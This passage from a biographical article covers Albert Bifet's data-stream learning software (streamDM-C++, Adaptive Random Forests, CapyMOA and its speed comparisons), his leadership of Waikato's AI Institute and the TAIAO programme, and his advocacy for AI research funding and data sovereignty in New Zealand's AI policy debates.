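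StreamDM runs only on Spark Streaming, which cuts a stream into small batches and spreads each batch over a cluster. The version in the April 2015 listing had three classifiers (naive Bayes, a perceptron and stochastic gradient descent) and one method for grouping similar items, but no Hoeffding tree yet. Little is public about how Huawei used the library or how well it performed.

Bifet, Zhang and colleagues described a separate program, streamDM-C++, in *Extremely Fast Decision Tree Mining for Evolving Data Streams* (2017), after Bifet had left Huawei. A large Chinese city can have nearly ten million mobile subscribers, and their phones and the network produce over ten terabytes of data a day even after compression. Huawei found VFML, the C toolkit that Pedro Domingos and Geoff Hulten wrote for their original trees, too inefficient for this much data. streamDM-C++ implements the same kind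 of tree in C++ and adds Bifet and Gavaldà's Hoeffding Adaptive Tree and several ensembles.

Its basic tree processed a million artificial items in 3.7 to 7.2 seconds. Across the 14 datasets, it was 2 to 34 times as fast as VFML's tree and used less than a hundredth of the memory on all but one. It was about twice as fast as MOA with identical accuracy, as one would expect from the same algorithm in a faster language. The adaptive tree was more accurate than the basic one on every dataset except Poker-Hand, where accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

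The paper's results for the Electricity dataset and Forest Covertype, a dataset of forest plots, are swapped. As printed, the basic tree took 0.34 seconds to process 581,012 forest records and 7.75 seconds to process 45,312 electricity records. In the 2009 tests, the forest data had taken 27 times as long as the electricity data. The error doesn't affect the comparison between programs.

According to the paper, Huawei used streamDM-C++ extensively, and three of the authors worked there. The experiments use public datasets for confidentiality, so they show that the program is fast but don't measure its effect on Huawei's network.

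### Random forests, a textbook and the move to Python

At Télécom Paris, Bifet worked with Gomes and others on **Adaptive Random Forests**, which they published in 2017. A random forest is a form of bagging in which each tree considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split, so that the trees don't all rely on the same ones. The streaming version gives each tree two alarms for changes in the data. The first, more sensitive alarm starts training a replacement tree in the background, and the second swaps it in. ADWIN Bagging, by contrast, starts with an untrained replacement after a change, and may remove a different tree from the one that raised the alarm. The forest's trees work independently, so they can also be trained in parallel without losing accuracy.

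*Ensemble Methods*, a chapter in *Machine Learning for Data Streams*, describes the 2017 version of random forests for streams as a strong contender and reports that earlier versions could not compete with the best bagging and boosting methods. Bifet helped develop the method and write the chapter, so this is not an independent assessment. MIT Press published the book, which he wrote with Gavaldà, Holmes and Pfahringer, in 2018. It also serves as a course in MOA. At the end of the chapter, readers run naive Bayes, a Hoeffding tree and several ensembles on a stream of a million items, first without drift and then with it.

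MOA is written in Java, but many newer users prefer Python. In 2018 Jacob Montiel, Jesse Read, Bifet and Talel Abdessalem published scikit-multiflow, which brought MOA's methods, including Leveraging Bagging, to Python. It later merged with Creme, another Python library for streams, to form River. *River* (2020), the paper that introduced the library, lists Bifet last among its eleven authors and appeared in a journal in 2021. River handles one item at a time and stores it as a set of names and values, so new features can appear mid-stream. For example, a spam filter can start counting a word the first time it occurs. But most of River's code is in Python, which runs much more slowly than Java.

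### CapyMOA

CapyMOA is a Python library that passes heavy computation to MOA's Java code through a bridge called JPype (Gomes, Lee and colleagues, *CapyMOA*, 2025), so it keeps MOA's implementations of established methods. Users can also write new methods in Python or connect models from PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks.

Each stream in CapyMOA has a schema that fixes the number and type of its features in advance. This prevents a misspelled feature name from passing unnoticed as a new feature, as can happen in River, but it gives up some of River's flexibility. CapyMOA also has a simpler notation for artificial drift, in which the user lists one source, the position of the change and the next source. It can score drift detectors on their delay, on how many changes they find and on the accuracy of the classifier that uses them.

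For a speed test, Gomes and colleagues used Streaming Random Patches, a method that Gomes, Read and Bifet published in 2019. It trains each model on a random selection of both items and features. With 30 models and 100,000 artificial items, the average times were:

| Library | Seconds |
|---|---|
| CapyMOA | 34 |
| MOA | 36 |
| River | 1,396 |
| scikit-multiflow | 4,524 |

CapyMOA was about 41 times as fast as River, handling roughly 2,900 items a second against 72. It matched MOA's speed, so the bridge between Python and Java adds almost no delay. Its lead over River comes from running Java code, so a new method written in plain Python would not get the same benefit. The test covers only one demanding algorithm on one dataset, and the gap could be quite different for a simple model.

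*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) still treats MOA as the reference library in Java and describes CapyMOA as a strong candidate for that role in Python. Gomes, now at Victoria University of Wellington, is listed first among CapyMOA's twelve authors and Bifet last. Five of the twelve, including Bifet and Pfahringer, list Waikato's AI Institute as their affiliation.

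## Directing Waikato's AI Institute and arguing for AI research in New Zealand

Since returning to Waikato as a professor in 2019, Bifet has worked on streams of environmental data. He leads TAIAO, a seven-year programme with NZ$13 million, before sales tax, from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). The name is short for *Time-Evolving Data Science / Artificial Intelligence for Advanced Open Environmental Science*, and *taiao* is also a Māori word for the natural world. The programme's stated aims are to develop new methods for learning from environmental data in real time, an open-source framework to run them, and public datasets that let other researchers check the results.

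Environmental data suits his field because it arrives continuously and its patterns change. A program that learned a river's behaviour over several dry years may predict floods badly in a wet one. Many organisations hold the data, so TAIAO began with a shared software platform, which went live in March 2020 according to the University of Waikato's *Artificial intelligence used to tackle environmental challenges* (2021). Waikato built it with the weather forecaster MetService, the engineering firm Beca and three other universities.

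One project, with the forestry research institute Scion, studies how water moves through forests. The University of Waikato's *Researchers shape the future of artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that planes have scanned seven forests and that thousands of wireless sensors send readings every hour. Five thousand sensors would send 120,000 readings a day, which the C++ program from Bifet's work with Huawei could probably process in about a second. Missing readings and changing conditions are likely to cause more trouble than processing speed.

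TAIAO's researchers also use AI to spot pests in trail-camera pictures and to track forests of kahikatea, a native tree, in satellite photographs, according to Scimex's *Artificial intelligence spots pests in trail cams, and tracks indigenous plants*. The pest work is closer to ordinary image recognition than to stream learning. Koh, Bifet and colleagues, in *Time-Evolving Data Science and Artificial Intelligence for Advanced Open Environmental Science (TAIAO)* (2024), put the programme in its fourth year, so it should end in about 2027. Its practical effect is hard to judge because the university, in its 2022 account, explains what the data is for but gives no measured change in water quality or pest numbers.

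### The institute and its record

The University of Waikato opened its AI Institute, Te Ipu o te Mahara, on 27 April 2021 in its Division of Health, Engineering, Computing and Science. The university translates the name as "A Receptacle of Consciousness". Bifet became director, with Bernhard Pfahringer, Eibe Frank and Te Taka Keegan as co-directors. Keegan works on technology for te reo Māori, the Māori language.

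The institute's stated purpose is to turn Waikato's research into products and businesses. Wright (2021) reported in *NZ AI Institute to make AI accessible to all* that Bifet wanted the university to find solutions and industry to put them to use. His example was a prototype for the parking company Parkable that uses cameras instead of sensors to find free spaces. The program processes the video on a few cheap computers nearby, which saves the cost of sending it all to a cloud service.

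Waikato already had one commercial success, WEKA. The software is free, but a company that sells a product containing it must publish that product's code unless it buys a separate licence. Income from those licences paid for an Nvidia DGX A100, which the university described as New Zealand's most powerful computer for AI. Bifet hoped to repeat that success, but the university had installed the machine before the institute opened, so it was not a result of his directorship.

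In May 2021 Bifet was planning a master's degree in AI for the following year, along with courses for executives, line managers, technicians and schools. By the end of 2022 the university had created a doctoral project with the Chiefs, a professional rugby team, on what influences a winning performance. The University of Waikato's *About the Artificial Intelligence Institute*, as it stood in July 2026, lists seven doctoral students. Three work on data streams, and the others' subjects include coastal erosion and language models for te reo Māori. The associate members include both of Bifet's Barcelona advisers and many of his other co-authors, among them João Gama, Indrė Žliobaitė and Heitor Murilo Gomes.

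Reported download totals for WEKA vary. In 2021 the university credited it with more than ten million. In *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’*, Eley (2026) reports that Bifet, still the institute's director, gave a figure of more than five million. Both statements can be literally true, but the totals are best treated as rough.

### The case against only buying AI

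Bifet has argued publicly for AI research mostly through the Artificial Intelligence Researchers Association (AIRA), which represents AI researchers in New Zealand. It formed in 2021 and held its first event that April at Hobbiton, a film set in the Waikato region. By November it had more than 315 members, and Bifet's university profile now lists over 500. He was first its secretary and later its co-chair.

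AIRA's first publication was a white paper that Bifet led with Richard Green, Daniel Wilson and Mengjie Zhang, each from a different university. In *Aotearoa New Zealand Artificial Intelligence*, Bifet, Green and colleagues (2021) gave three reasons to invest in AI research: to build systems that reflect local values, to keep the profits in the country and to raise New Zealand's low productivity. Aotearoa is the Māori name for New Zealand.

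The argument about profits draws on an earlier study of AI and jobs. If AI destroys more jobs than it creates, the government will have to support people who lose their work, which will be easier if the profits have stayed in New Zealand. The argument about values is about control. A country that only buys AI depends on foreign companies to decide what the software does and where the data goes, and a small market has little power to change their decisions.

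Control matters especially for data sovereignty, the claim of a people or country to control how data about them is held and used. Many Māori regard data as a *taonga*, a treasure, and fear that outsiders will use it in ways that harm them. Bifet and colleagues mention federated learning as a possible solution. Each data owner trains a copy of a model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model, so the data never leaves. This solves only part of the problem, because whoever runs the combined model can still decide how to use it.

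Bifet and colleagues wanted New Zealand to quadruple its number of permanent AI academics in nine years, doubling it by 2024 and again by 2030. They also wanted 20 professorships, 70% more government funding for AI research, more Māori-led research and a public register of the algorithms that government agencies use, including each algorithm's results on measures of bias. AIRA's members would receive much of the research money, so they have a financial interest in the proposals.

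WEKA is a harder problem for the argument. Bifet and colleagues cite it, along with the statistics language R, as proof of New Zealand's strength in AI, yet they call the effect on the national economy "surprisingly small". Good research evidently doesn't keep the profits in the country, especially when anyone can download the results for free. They propose bringing researchers and companies closer together through industry labs, innovation hubs for small firms and support for start-ups. This is plausible, but WEKA had been available for 25 years by then, and they don't explain why those links hadn't formed.

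Keegan's work at the institute better shows what local development can achieve. He and a master's student, Kingsley Eng, have built an artificial voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of te reo Māori. They recorded a language expert from the region reading roughly 2,200 sentences, and the software learned from small units of sound how she pronounces each part of a word. A large company has little commercial reason to make a voice for one dialect. Keegan calls the approach "sovereign AI", meaning that the technology stays within its own community. However, Google funded the work through an unsolicited, unrestricted award, and the university's AI computer came from Nvidia. In practice, local control means control of the data and the finished system, while foreign companies still supply much of the money and equipment.

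AIRA issued a new edition of the white paper in 2024. The NZ Herald credited it to four professors, one each from Waikato, Canterbury, Auckland and Victoria University of Wellington. The 2021 authors came from the same four universities, so Bifet was very probably the one from Waikato. The vision and recommendations had hardly changed, according to Wright (2024) in *Getting strategic with national AI*, but the deadlines for doubling the number of academics had moved to 2027 and 2033. The target date for the vision, a country full of companies that produce and export AI, was still 2030, three years before the last of the researchers meant to support those companies would arrive.

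Bifet was also the contact for *Te Ara Paerangi*, the Artificial Intelligence Researchers Association (AIRA)'s submission to a government review of the research system. AIRA proposed a national AI centre that would belong to no single institution and have steady basic funding. It complained that researchers waste time and money competing for grants, and suggested giving every active academic $5,000 a year to spend on research as they chose.

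The government later adopted something like the centre but kept the competition for funding. In December 2025 it chose five bids to develop further for a national AI research platform, according to MBIE's *Concepts selected for AI Research Platform* (2025). The platform is worth up to $70 million over seven years, more than five times TAIAO's budget over the same length of time. Waikato and Canterbury submitted one of the five bids, which were chosen from 108 entries. Their proposal, "Outdoor AI", covers systems for farms, orchards and fisheries, and its director is Geoffrey Holmes, Bifet's long-standing co-author. The result was due in late May 2026, according to the University of Waikato's *Waikato-Canterbury team pitches to transform New Zealand’s primary industries with AI* (2026).

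### The AI Blueprint and the national strategy

Bifet has also worked with industry through AI Forum New Zealand, which its member organisations fund. He was deputy chair of the steering committee for the forum's *AI Blueprint for Aotearoa* (2024) and led its group on the environment. The Blueprint's goal was to make the country a "world-leading hub for responsible AI innovation" by 2030. It suggested measuring this partly by New Zealand's rise in international rankings, from 49th to the top 30 for government readiness and from 36th to the top 25 in the Global AI Index.

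Much of the Blueprint's reasoning resembles AIRA's. The Blueprint warns against becoming "mere consumers of technology developed for overseas audiences", and its environment chapter calls for open data and respect for Māori data sovereignty. But the AI Forum wanted companies and universities to publish statements of their AI plans and investments, starting with Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft, and expected this to build momentum without much new public money. AIRA had named dominant foreign platform companies as the danger and public research funding as the remedy. Bifet had a leading part in both documents and may well see them as complementary, since a small country can hardly avoid working with those companies.

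The May 2026 edition of AI Forum New Zealand's *AI Blueprint for Aotearoa* barely changes the vision, which is now to be a global leader in "innovative, responsible and inclusive AI", but it adds two subjects. Work on *social licence*, meaning public acceptance, will start by measuring how much people trust AI now. *Sustainable AI* covers economic resilience and national sovereignty as well as energy use. AIRA made sustainable AI one of its four areas of focus in 2021. Bifet still appears with the AI Forum's executive council in Newman's *Ai in a Human World* (2026), and his university profile describes him as an observer there.

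The government's own plan came out in July 2025. A draft dated the month before, *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), became public through an official information request. Three quotations open it, and one is AIRA's vision of companies "producing and exporting AI technologies", with Bifet's name beneath it as co-chair. MBIE's *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the final version, has none of the three. The changes went well beyond the opening page:

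| | Draft, June 2025 | Final version, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | More organisations that use, deploy and design AI | Faster uptake of AI by businesses |
| Place of research | First of five principles | Last chapter before the conclusion |
| Quotation from AIRA | On the opening page | Gone |
| Measures of success | AI research spending, business use, student numbers and an international ranking | None |

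The science minister, Shane Reti, described the final strategy in a foreword as "deliberately focused on practical adoption rather than high-end development". MBIE reasons that a large general-purpose model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and needs data that a few large companies control. It concludes that New Zealand would do better to adapt such models quickly to its farms and hospitals.

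That is a good argument against trying to rival OpenAI, but AIRA hadn't proposed doing so. Bifet and colleagues had written that New Zealand could not match large countries' funding and should concentrate on a few sectors. AIRA and MBIE disagree instead about how much expertise a country needs to adapt other people's AI well. The 2021 white paper compares AI to a car, which anyone can learn to drive but only trained people can build. MBIE is relying mainly on people who use AI, though its strategy leaves some room for those who build it. The strategy keeps a passage praising WEKA, supports specialised local products and mentions research funds for which AI projects can apply.

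### Bias, openness and regulation

In 2021, Bifet named bias, discrimination, privacy and "especially data sovereignty" as risks of AI. He thought Māori expertise in data sovereignty could be a contribution to the world. He has also worked on discrimination as a technical problem. *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (2023), which he wrote with first author Zichong Wang and ten others, was one of six papers to win a best-paper award that year at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing.

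Suppose a bank has approved too few loans for women and trains a program on its past decisions. If the data is stored in a file, the bank can count the approvals for each group and rebalance the data before training. In a stream, the program processes each application only once, and the imbalance may grow or shrink as applicants and lending rules change. Fair Sampling over Stream, a method by Wang, Bifet and their co-authors, rebalances the data as it arrives and then passes it to an ordinary stream classifier.

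They also devised Fairness Bonded Utility, a single score for the trade-off between fairness and predictive performance that makes methods easier to compare. In their experiments, their method did better than earlier ones for making online learning fair. But they designed both the method and the score, so tests by other researchers would be stronger evidence. Any method that rebalances between groups also has to know which group each person belongs to, and a bank may not be allowed to collect that information.

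Bifet sympathises with the advocates of openness in the debate over the dangers of advanced AI. In a comment for the Science Media Centre, he contrasted Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who worry about the technology's dangers, with Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who worry more that excessive rules will stop useful research. He thought LeCun had "a good point" and that Bengio and Hinton might unintentionally help companies that want to protect their business by banning open research, open-source code and open models. He added that fear of AI is old, and traced the first warning to Samuel Butler's 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper.

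Bifet's objection to limits on research and on sharing its results is unsurprising, given his career in open-source software. But openness is easier to defend for MOA than for the most powerful models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, even if it turns out to help with serious crimes. His objection is compatible with rules on how people use AI, and the white paper he led in 2021 recommended a task force to develop standards and regulations for that use. It also criticised the government's voluntary Algorithm Charter as vague and argued that agencies should be able to explain each decision.

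Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, puts regulation first. In *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’ but short on managing* (Lensen, 2025), he described New Zealand as among "the most relaxed nations" on AI rules and questioned the economic claims behind the national strategy. He, Christopher McGavin and the legal scholar Cassandra Mudgway then wrote an open letter to the prime minister and the leader of the opposition, which they published on 1 September 2025 with the support of more than 20 experts.

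The letter calls for binding regulation in proportion to risk and a national body to oversee AI. According to IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation*, the letter cites low public trust, fake intimate images made without the subject's consent, discriminatory decision systems and the possible manipulation of Māori narratives. The Spinoff's *Flight of the Conchords and AI* reported that the Green Party's leaders later signed too. Bifet was not one of the letter's authors, and it is unclear whether he signed it.

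Lensen and Bifet both want standards for AI and worry about discrimination and Māori data, but their priorities differ. Bifet's white paper starts with research funding, while Lensen starts with the law because, he argues, people are already being harmed. By August 2026 Lensen had seen little progress, and he told The Spinoff in *If AI is about to upend everything, where’s all the AI policy?* that the country "continues to fall behind on regulation".
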